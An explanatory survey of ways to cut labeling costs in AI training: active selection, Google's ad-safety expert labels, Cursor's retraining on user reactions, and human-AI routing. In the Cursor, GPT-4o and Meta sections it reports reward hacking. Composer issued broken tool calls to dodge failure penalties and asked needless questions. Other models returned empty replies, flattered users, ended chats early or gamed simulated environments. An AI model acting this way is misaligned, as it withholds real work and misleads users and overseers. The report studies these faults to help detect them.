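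The labeled fraction remained high. AERO sent about 52% of prompts to the judge in the first 100 steps and 45% in the last 100, if each step used 128 prompts, as the baseline's totals imply. The rule always divides a batch into two groups, so it keeps sending prompts for labeling even when the reward models have little left to learn. A deployed service would probably need a fixed threshold instead. The service would also have to generate 20 replies for every candidate prompt, or 200 million replies for 10 million episodes a day.

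Singhal and colleagues used a reward model as the judge and did not study deployment. They ran the Llama-3-8B experiment only once. As with other disagreement rules, nobody checks a mistake that all the reward models share, and their method also uses that mistake as a training label.

### When random choice is just as good

Other experiments found little benefit from active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that first picks the prompts on which the chatbot's replies are least predictable, then the pairs of replies with the largest estimated gap in reward. Across models with up to seven billion weights, the method had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random. In one test with GPT-5-mini as the judge, a model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 85% of the time, compared with 66% for a model trained on actively selected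 pairs.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already have most of the knowledge they need, so a random sample of their replies gives enough guidance. Their method used the chatbot's own probabilities instead of a set of separate reward models, and all the replies came from one chatbot. The method's failure is therefore weak evidence against AERO or the Gemma experiment, but it does suggest that looking for large gaps may work less well without replies from many different models.

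The active method took 181 seconds per training cycle on one processor, about 20 times as long as random choice. Whether this matters depends on the price of a label. At a hypothetical $4 per processor-hour, the extra time costs 19 cents per cycle, which is a lot compared with the price of a quick judgment from an AI rater but very little compared with a $20 expert label.

Active selection did help in one case, when Gemma-2B trained on the judgments of a reward model designed for safety. Random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average score on general benchmarks by almost 10 points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left the score almost unchanged. In an extreme example of a misleading reward, one run with the same two models taught Gemma-2B to return an empty reply to all 16 test prompts, and the reward model still rated it above the original model more than 70%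 of the time.

### Uncertainty that affects behavior

A reward model can be uncertain about many things that never affect what an agent does. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, make this idea precise for an agent that learns from a fixed recording of past behavior. They prove that its shortfall compared with the best policy is at most

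(a term that depends only on the recording) + (a multiple of the reward uncertainty along the best policy's path)

Labels can reduce only the second term. Labeling situations that the best policy never reaches tightens this limit only if those labels also reduce uncertainty about the situations it does reach.

Nobody knows the best policy's path in advance, so the method, called SURE, estimates it. It takes the moments in the recording that the current agent values most and finds earlier ones that tend to lead to them. It gives each moment a reachability score ρ, partly based on how common such moments are in the recording in case the agent's estimates are wrong. If σ is the reward model's uncertainty, the method labels the moment with the highest value of

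ρ × σ²/(1 + σ²)

In a hypothetical maze, a remote corner has σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.01, while a doorway near the likely route has σ² = 0.25 and ρ = 0.05. The corner scores 0.005 and the doorway scores 0.01, so the method labels the doorway, although the reward model is more uncertain about the corner.

The experiments measured how much of the recording each method had to label to reach 95% of the performance possible with complete labels:

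| Task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In the large maze, choosing by uncertainty alone was barely better than choosing at random. It helped more with the running robot, whose recording was more complex and contained less information about which moments lead to good results. In a smaller test with two rooms, SURE needed labels for 3.17% of the recording.

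These savings are much closer to what a deployed service would need, because SURE chooses which recorded moments to label instead of which replies to compare. But SURE was tested on a fixed set of recordings, and its labels were the task's true rewards, so they contained no human error. The method also retrains the agent after each label, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

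The result also depends on SURE lowering its reward estimates wherever it is uncertain, which gives the agent little reason to seek out unfamiliar situations. Without that correction, an agent may be drawn to situations where the reward model is wrong, as the chatbot that returned empty replies was. So a developer who trains on uncorrected reward estimates can't safely ignore uncertainty about behavior that a good model would never choose.

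## Google's ad-safety classifiers and a few hundred expert labels

Software supplied the labels in most of these experiments, either as an AI judge or as a known score. A team at Google Ads instead tested selection with human experts. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how the team trained language models to recognize ads that break Google's policies. One model's agreement with experts was up to 65% higher after training on fewer than 500 expert-labeled examples than after training on about 100,000 labels from non-specialist crowd workers.

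Google's ad review already resembles the loop from deployment to retraining. According to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*, AI removes some ads and sends harder cases to trained reviewers, whose decisions help build new training data. The experiment is about which ads those reviewers should see.

### Finding pairs on the boundary

The method works in rounds:

1. A general-purpose language model reads a description of the policy and labels a large pool of ads, for example as clickbait or benign.
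2. Software groups similar ads into clusters, separately for each label.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the software looks for pairs of ads that lie close together but have different labels.
4. Experts judge the ads in these pairs. If there are too many pairs for the budget, those that cover more of the pool come first.
5. A random part of the expert labels goes into a test set, and the rest train the model.
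6. The retrained model starts the next round. The process stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when it stops improving.

Suppose the model flags "Doctors are stunned by this sleep trick" and passes "Doctors share a simple sleep trick". If the experts agree with both verdicts, the boundary between clickbait and benign ads lies somewhere between the two. If they call both clickbait, the model's boundary has to move.

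This also helps with rare violations. Fewer than 1% of ads in Google's live traffic are clickbait, but violations made up about 40% of the final expert-labeled sets. One set of about 650 ads therefore contained roughly 260 violations. If 1% of ads broke the policy, finding 260 violations by random sampling would take about 26,000 labels.

Krause and Chang write that the process can handle hundreds of billions of examples. In a pool of 100 billion, 650 expert labels would cover 0.00000065% of the examples. But a model must first label the whole pool, which is itself expensive. Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) describe a way to reduce that cost in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*. They filter the ads, remove duplicates and group the rest into clusters. A language model then reviews one ad per cluster, and they copy its decision to the others.

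### Cohen's kappa

Google measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two experts agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For example, two experts judging 100 ads might both flag 30 and both pass 50, while each flags 10 that the other passes. They agree on 80% of the ads, and each flags 40%. If each flagged 40% at random, they would both flag 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and both pass 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

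Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two veterinarians examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether each dog was fit for breeding, and agreed on 53. Kappa was only 0.18, because almost every eye passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the eyes failed, but kept the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

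If two reviewers each misjudge a random 5% of ads, their kappa is 0.80 when 40% of the ads break the policy and 0.14 when 1% do. A developer who compares kappas from a selected set and from ordinary traffic needs to account for the difference in violation rates.

### Four comparisons

The team trained two small versions of Google's Gemini model on two tasks. Experts agreed with one another slightly less on the harder task. Each crowd-labeled dataset had about 100,000 labels, about 95% of them benign.

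| Model size | Task | Expert-labeled ads for training | Kappa after crowd labels | Kappa after expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion weights | Easier | About 400 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion weights | Harder | About 250 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion weights | Easier | About 400 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion weights | Harder | About 250 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did about as well with a few hundred expert labels as with 100,000 crowd labels. The larger model did much better with the expert labels. On the harder task, its score rose from 0.23 to 0.38, which is the 65% increase in the headline result.

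A kappa of 0.38 is still low agreement. If the model flagged 40% of the test ads, it would have agreed with an expert on about 70% of them, whereas a model that passed every ad would agree on 60%. The test ads came from the same boundary pairs as the training ads, so they were probably harder than ordinary ones. The test set for this task had only about 150 ads, so by a rough calculation, chance alone could move the measured kappa by about 0.15 in either direction, which is as large as the improvement.

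Counting the test ads, experts labeled about 650 ads for the easier task and 400 for the harder one. Two experts judged each ad, so the easier task took about 1,300 judgments. At the hypothetical price of $20 per judgment, these would cost $26,000. The 100,000 crowd labels would cost less than that if each cost under 26 cents, so using far less data does not guarantee lower spending.

### The 10,000-fold figure

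In the controlled experiments, the expert training sets were about 250 to 400 times smaller than the crowd-labeled ones. Krause and Chang write that Google's production systems, which use larger models, have needed up to 10,000 times less data with the same or better quality, but they give no label counts or kappas for these systems. A 10,000-fold cut from 100,000 labels would leave ten, so the original production datasets were presumably much larger. For example, five million labels would shrink to 500.

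### How much of the gain came from selection

Google's experiment cannot show how much the choice of ads mattered. The expert-labeled sets differed from the crowd-labeled ones in who judged the ads, which ads they judged and how many of those ads broke the policy. A third group of models, trained on a few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels, would have helped separate these effects, but the team did not report one.

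Other experiments suggest that selection accounts for only part of a 250-fold reduction in labels. In *General Hazard Detection* (2026), models that recognize safety violations on construction sites and in warehouses needed 65% to 73% fewer labels with active learning than with a full set of about 4,000, a three- to fourfold reduction. *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) compared active learning with random choice, which Google's experiment did not. Its classifiers learned from human labels and from variations that a language model wrote. Choosing examples from different clusters gave an F1 score of 71.5, compared with 66.0 for random choice. F1, scored here from 0 to 100, combines the share of violations that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

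Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a larger saving in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, which covers similar classifiers at Meta. They had a model answer six times for each of 677 labeled examples and kept the 61 on which its answers conflicted. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.87 from all 677. Training on the more than 500 examples that the model always got right gave 0.79. The filter for conflicting answers needs no labels, so a developer could apply it before paying any experts. Liu and colleagues did not test 61 random examples either, but the weak result from the easy examples suggests that the choice of examples mattered.

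Selecting which examples to label can also give worse results than choosing them at random. This happened about 52% of the time in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification* (Ghose and Nguyen, 2024), which compared four selection methods with random choice across five datasets and seven types of classifier. The exception was RoBERTa, an older language model retrained in full each round. It did worse with selection only 8% of the time, but its average gain was about 1%. These results may understate the value of selection for ad safety, because the study tested no large language models and its datasets had no category as rare as clickbait.

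### Label quality and label quantity

Crowd workers labeling Google's ads agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. At a 40% violation rate, a kappa of 0.41 corresponds to disagreement on about 28% of ads.

Random errors on that scale would not explain the result. If random errors flip a share e of yes-or-no labels, each label is worth roughly (1 − 2e)² of a correct one for training. When e is 28%, that is about 0.19, so 100,000 crowd labels would be worth about 19,000 correct ones, far more than the experts provided. A more plausible explanation is that crowd workers misunderstood the policy in consistent ways or mostly labeled obviously benign ads. In either case, more labels of the same kind would help little.

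Experts also disagree with each other, and choosing ads more carefully cannot resolve an even split. Boundary-pair selection may increase disagreement, because ads that are hard for the model to classify are often ambiguous to people too.

A model can agree with the experts somewhat more than they agree with one another, although Krause and Chang treat the experts' agreement as the model's ceiling. That agreement was a kappa of 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. At 0.78, with 40% of ads in violation, two experts disagree on about 11% of ads. If a model matches one of them on those ads and both of them on the rest, its average kappa with the two is about 0.89.

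Models sometimes agree with people more closely than people agree with one another. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images, and their average agreement with one another was 0.53 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close grades. An AI judge's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.73. *Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods for calculating semantic similarity* (2022) reports similar cases for judgments of how alike two words are, and recommends setting the upper limit for models by comparing the averages of separate groups of people.

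Google's models stopped improving at 0.56 and 0.38, well below either limit, so expert disagreement probably wasn't the cause. Model size is a more likely cause, because the larger model gained much more from the same process.

Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa was above 0.8. The 0.8 threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb from Google's own tasks, because the larger model improved on the harder task with expert labels whose kappa was 0.78. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo argue in *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) that fixed thresholds are unreasonable for crowd labels on subjective topics, where people's backgrounds and training vary widely.

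A developer can get better labels by paying several people to judge each item, but Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* notes that this greatly raises the cost per item. Having a second person correct the first one's work may be cheaper. Google researchers tested this on translation ratings and got better ratings without doubling the cost, according to Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*.

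### When the policy changes

Google has to retrain its classifiers when policies change or advertisers invent new violations. In the worst case, the team needs a completely new dataset. Replacing a few hundred labels is much easier than replacing 100,000, but it can still be slow. Liu and colleagues write that expert reviewers at Meta take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections can add several weeks.

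Google has also developed a method that avoids retraining. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds past cases similar to a new ad and adds them to a language model's prompt to help it judge the ad. To cover a new type of violation, reviewers add examples to the collection of cases, and Google can start enforcing the rule within days.

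Written rules can also replace some of the examples. In *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), people and language models write descriptions of forbidden images, and software compares each ad with them. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) trains a nine-billion-parameter model to apply whatever policy it is given. The training data labels the same content differently under different policies, so the model has to rely on the policy instead of memorizing answers. The developer can change the rules by editing the text, but still needs labels to check that the model follows the new version.

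Boundary-pair selection, like selection by disagreement, can miss a new kind of violation if the model passes every case. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an ad-review system in which people check a sample of ads after the automated checks, and their labels are used in later training. If some of that sample is random, it can include violations that the model passed.

### From ads to open-ended episodes

The method transfers most easily to narrow yes-or-no questions about an AI system's work, such as whether a support chatbot promised a refund that company policy forbids. These violations may be as rare as clickbait ads. A classifier could search millions of conversations for borderline cases, and experts would then label a few hundred of them.

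Google's method is harder to apply to the overall quality of an episode. A coding agent's work can be correct but badly organized, or elegant but insecure, so there may be no single boundary between good and bad episodes to search. Similarity between episodes is also less informative. Two agents might take the same 50 steps, except that one deletes a folder it should have kept. Software could easily place these episodes in the same cluster, and copying the successful episode's verdict to the other would then hide the failure.

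An ad's label also remains useful until the policy changes, while a rating of a chatbot's reply loses value as the chatbot changes. A few hundred labels may therefore do more to improve a classifier that checks the chatbot than to improve the chatbot itself.

A developer can't use boundary pairs to estimate how often a system fails, because most ads had no chance of being selected and weighting can't correct for that. The developer still needs a random sample to estimate the failure rate.

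## Cursor's retraining on its users' reactions

Google's team needed a few hundred expert labels for each task. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has retrained two of its models on users' reactions, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. This feedback arrives as people work, so the company can release new model versions several times a day.

Few developers do this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which covers how coding agents are trained, notes that most uses of user feedback are still offline. Developers extract it from old logs and save it for a later round of training.

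SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, completing the purchase in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). The product was renamed Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

### Teaching Tab when to show nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change to the code. It runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Paying people to judge every request would cost more than $4 million a day, even at one cent each.

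Wrong suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes nobody could guess the next change from the code alone. The model therefore has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this with a simplified reward:

- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the user would accept with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

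0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 10% chance of acceptance, showing it gives an average reward of −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. At 60%, the average reward is 0.35. These two rewards set the threshold at 25%, and a developer who wanted a threshold of 40% could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

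A developer could instead leave the model alone and filter its output. GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, used a small second model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used a policy gradient method, which changes the model's weights in proportion to

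the average of R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the state of the code, a is the action the model took, π(a | s) is the probability of taking it, and R is the reward. ∇ gives the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

The average is correct only if the actions came from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

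The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old accept rate was 30%, users rejected 70 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. In the same time, the new model would make 79 suggestions and users would reject about 49. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving out suggestions that people did not want.

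Tab fits the low-stakes definition well, because a programmer sees each suggestion before it enters the code and can reject it with almost no effort. One weakness is that users can't react to suggestions the model never shows. If Tab stopped making some kind of suggestion and users later started to want it, their reactions would reveal this only if Tab still showed one occasionally. Policy gradient methods allow for this by choosing actions partly at random.

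### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for longer work, in which an agent reads files, edits them and runs commands. It learns mainly in simulated coding environments. These can imitate a computer closely, but the person who gives the instructions is much harder to imitate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026 how Cursor adds training on real sessions:

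1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, collecting billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.
2. Software converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests that check for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the model being updated. The rewards are still so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

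*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two ways Cursor judges from users' behavior whether an agent did a good job. Cursor uses them to test changes to the software around the model. The first, "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's code that remains in the project after a fixed time. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether the user is satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably is, while one who pastes in an error report probably isn't. The language model can misread people, so a developer would need to check it against some human labels.

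People put careful work into the tests Cursor runs before release, including CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer. CursorBench grades code quality and how the agent works, as well as whether the code runs. Cursor's staff keep replacing its tasks as the way people use the product changes.

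Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that a later model, built jointly with SpaceXAI, was accidentally trained on an old copy of Cursor's own code. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, so Cursor left that score out of the announcement.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. The reported changes were:

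| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The gains are small, except the one in speed. If 10% of requests had led to a dissatisfied follow-up and the change is relative, the new rate would be about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The quality measures are probably also close to the rewards used in training, which makes them a weak check on whether those rewards were right. Small gains could still add up if Cursor can repeat them several times a day.

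### Two ways Composer avoided penalties

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a model might split code into needlessly small functions to get a better score for simplicity. Cursor found two cases of reward hacking in Composer's training on real sessions.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

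Suppose that the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. If Composer succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time, a real attempt gets −0.6 on average, while a broken call gets neither a reward nor a penalty. Tab learns to stay silent for the same reason, but Composer's user has asked for something and gets no useful work. Discarded examples could not have directly made broken calls more likely. The penalties for failed attempts probably did so indirectly, by making real attempts less common.

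Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, so a real attempt would again be the better choice. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they found the problem.

The other case was harder to recognize. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. This is often right, since Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and not to edit too eagerly. But a quirk in the reward meant that asking more questions was never a disadvantage, and without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the editing rate.

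### The human attention that remains

A user who got a broken call or a needless question was probably annoyed, but the reward software did not count the annoyance properly, so Composer did not have to fool anyone in either case. Someone had to notice the pattern, decide it was a fault and rewrite the rule, because more feedback of the same kind would not have helped.

Cursor's simulated training also needs monitoring. While training Composer 2, staff saw the model start leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal and ignoring its other tools. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes adding rewards to correct such behaviors as they appear.

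The amount of this work depends mainly on how often new faults appear, so it can grow much more slowly than the number of episodes, but it has to keep up with the releases. At one version every five hours, or about 34 a week, a team that checked the results once a day could miss a new fault through four or five versions.

Automatic alerts can help with faults that have an obvious symptom. Heule and Katz describe alerts that go off when tool errors rise well above the usual rate for a given tool and model. Such an alert might catch a sudden increase in broken calls, but it would miss a polite question because the question doesn't produce an error.

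A developer could also have people read a random sample of episodes from each version. At the hypothetical price of $20 per label, 100 episodes per version would cost about $9,600 a day. If a new fault affected 5% of episodes, the sample would almost certainly include an example of it. But each clarifying question might look reasonable on its own, so reviewers would also need to compare the rate of questions with the rate in earlier versions.

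### GPT-4o and a fault that users liked

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with people, is harder to detect this way because users may respond well to it. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

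The clicks carried useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI acknowledges that users sometimes prefer more agreeable replies.

The update did well in OpenAI's tests, but they did not reveal its sycophancy. The release process had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and the A/B tests did not measure it in enough detail. Hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it either, because some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Some testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable quantitative results.

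OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In the same statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

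OpenAI kept using feedback from users but gave human judgment more power over releases. It committed to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- consider an early trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback

### How stronger optimization changes a model

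*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that measured what happens as training gives more weight to a signal from users. The signal was the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, and its scores for ten earlier chatbot versions had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the number of hearts from real users.

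They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often use a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early. In one exchange, it said goodbye turn after turn while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

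Researchers found much of this by reading replies, a method they say does not scale. The version that earned the most hearts also had the worst problems, so it would have been chosen for release if hearts were the only test. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart predictor only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

The reward model also tended to give low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing a request. Removing some of these refusals from its training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

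### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more ways to cheat, since any step between the user's reaction and the reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and will object when it goes badly. Each attempted hack therefore becomes a bug report that helps improve the training.

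Models' behavior in simulations gives some support to this view. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions avoids that problem.

The argument works best for faults that users notice quickly, such as code that crashes. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. That condition failed for the broken tool calls and needless questions because of mistakes in the reward. It failed for sycophancy because the users' reactions were themselves misleading.

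Programmers can also approve of code whose problems appear later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%, and code complexity rose by 41%. Both increases lasted, and the analysis suggests they slowed later work.

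These results do not test Composer's retraining, because the projects adopted Cursor by March 2025, when users could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They are still relevant because the problems that He and colleagues measured built up over months, while Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Complicated code that works may also stay in a project for a long time, and the Keep Rate would count it as a success.

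Averages can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that training on simulated user feedback can produce harmful behavior that targets particular users. If the share of dissatisfied messages fell from 10% to 9.5% for 99% of users but doubled to 20% for the other 1%, the overall rate would still fall to 9.6%, and the new version would look like an improvement.

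Cursor's evidence therefore most strongly supports retraining on users' reactions for Tab, where users can judge a short suggestion almost at once. For Composer, reactions seem useful for small improvements as long as people keep checking what the model has learned. The case for using them is weaker in advice or companionship, where users may like a bad reply and never find out it was bad.

### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

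Jackson and colleagues expect agents to spend more time working in the background, perhaps returning to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then arrive less often, but they expect it to be clearer because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

A verdict on a finished result may not show which step was responsible. In its post on Composer 2.5, Cursor explains that one mistaken tool call among hundreds has little effect on the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the tools that actually exist. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward those with it, for that step only. This method requires finding the mistake first, and users' overall verdicts don't show where it is.

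Software can also extract more information from each session's record. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe feedback on coding agents in real use as noisy, delayed and sparse. They train a model to predict 24 features of an agent's behavior, along with the user's feedback where there is any. Because the features come from the session's record, episodes without feedback can still contribute to training.

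Long tasks also make rapid retraining more difficult. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new version every five hours, the user's reaction will usually be about a model Cursor has already replaced. Cursor could wait longer between releases, which would delay each correction, or train on older data, which Jackson and colleagues warn would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimization.

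The company is shifting the training of its newer models toward such tasks. Cursor writes that the reinforcement learning for Grok 4.7, another model built with SpaceXAI, gave more weight to problems that take many hours to complete.

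## Dividing the rating work between people and AI

Where users' reactions are a poor guide, a developer can have another AI model judge the episodes. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paid about $12 per 1,000 judgments from GPT-6, one of OpenAI's strongest models. At that price, judging 10 million episodes a day would cost $120,000 a day, while careful labels at the invented price of $20 each would cost $200 million a day.

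An AI rater can therefore label everything, but some of its labels will be wrong. Confidence-based routing tries to catch these errors by having people label only the items on which the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. The AI's labels stand for the rest. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way to combine human and AI labeling.

Uncertainty sampling, described earlier, picks items in much the same way, but its purpose is to improve a model. Routing is meant to produce a correct verdict on each item, so it helps only if people are better than the AI at judging the items it is unsure about.

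### When routing helps

The gain over using the AI alone is

share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − AI's accuracy on those items)

Suppose an AI rater judges 900 of 1,000 support conversations correctly, including 60 of the 100 on which it is least confident. If people take over those 100 and judge 75 correctly, the total rises to 915. If they judge only 55 correctly, it falls to 895.

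Routing helps only if the AI's confidence tracks its correctness, so that the items it is unsure about contain more than their share of errors. People also have to make their mistakes on different items from the AI, or they will do badly on the ones they receive. People's overall accuracy matters much less, because they never judge most of the items.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot had given real users. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

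The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and reach a verdict. It made 50 attempts per sentence, of which about 33 usually had a valid format. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of valid attempts that agreed with it was the AI's confidence. Because there were two possible verdicts, confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1.

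The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They had no special training in fact-checking and worked without AI help. Each sentence got 5.5 human ratings on average, and the majority decided.

With a threshold of 0.62, people took over 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total.

| Rater | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 unsure ones |
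|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 71.3% |

Both conditions held. When the AI was unsure, it was much less accurate, while people's accuracy fell by less. The 1.6-point improvement amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts.

Those 30 additional correct verdicts took about 1,540 human ratings. At the raters' average speed of 25 an hour, that is 61 hours, or about two hours per verdict, and sentences the AI was unsure about may well take longer than average. In a service with 10 million episodes a day, sending people 14.6% would mean 1.46 million episodes. Labeling each of them just once, at $20 a label, would cost $29 million a day. A developer with $2 million a day could send people only the 1% of episodes on which the AI was least confident.

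The selection found errors efficiently. The AI misjudged about 236 sentences, and 111 of these were among the 280 selected for human review. A random 280 would have contained about 34. But people never saw the other 125 errors, because the AI was confident about those sentences. Even if reviewers had judged all 280 correctly, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%.

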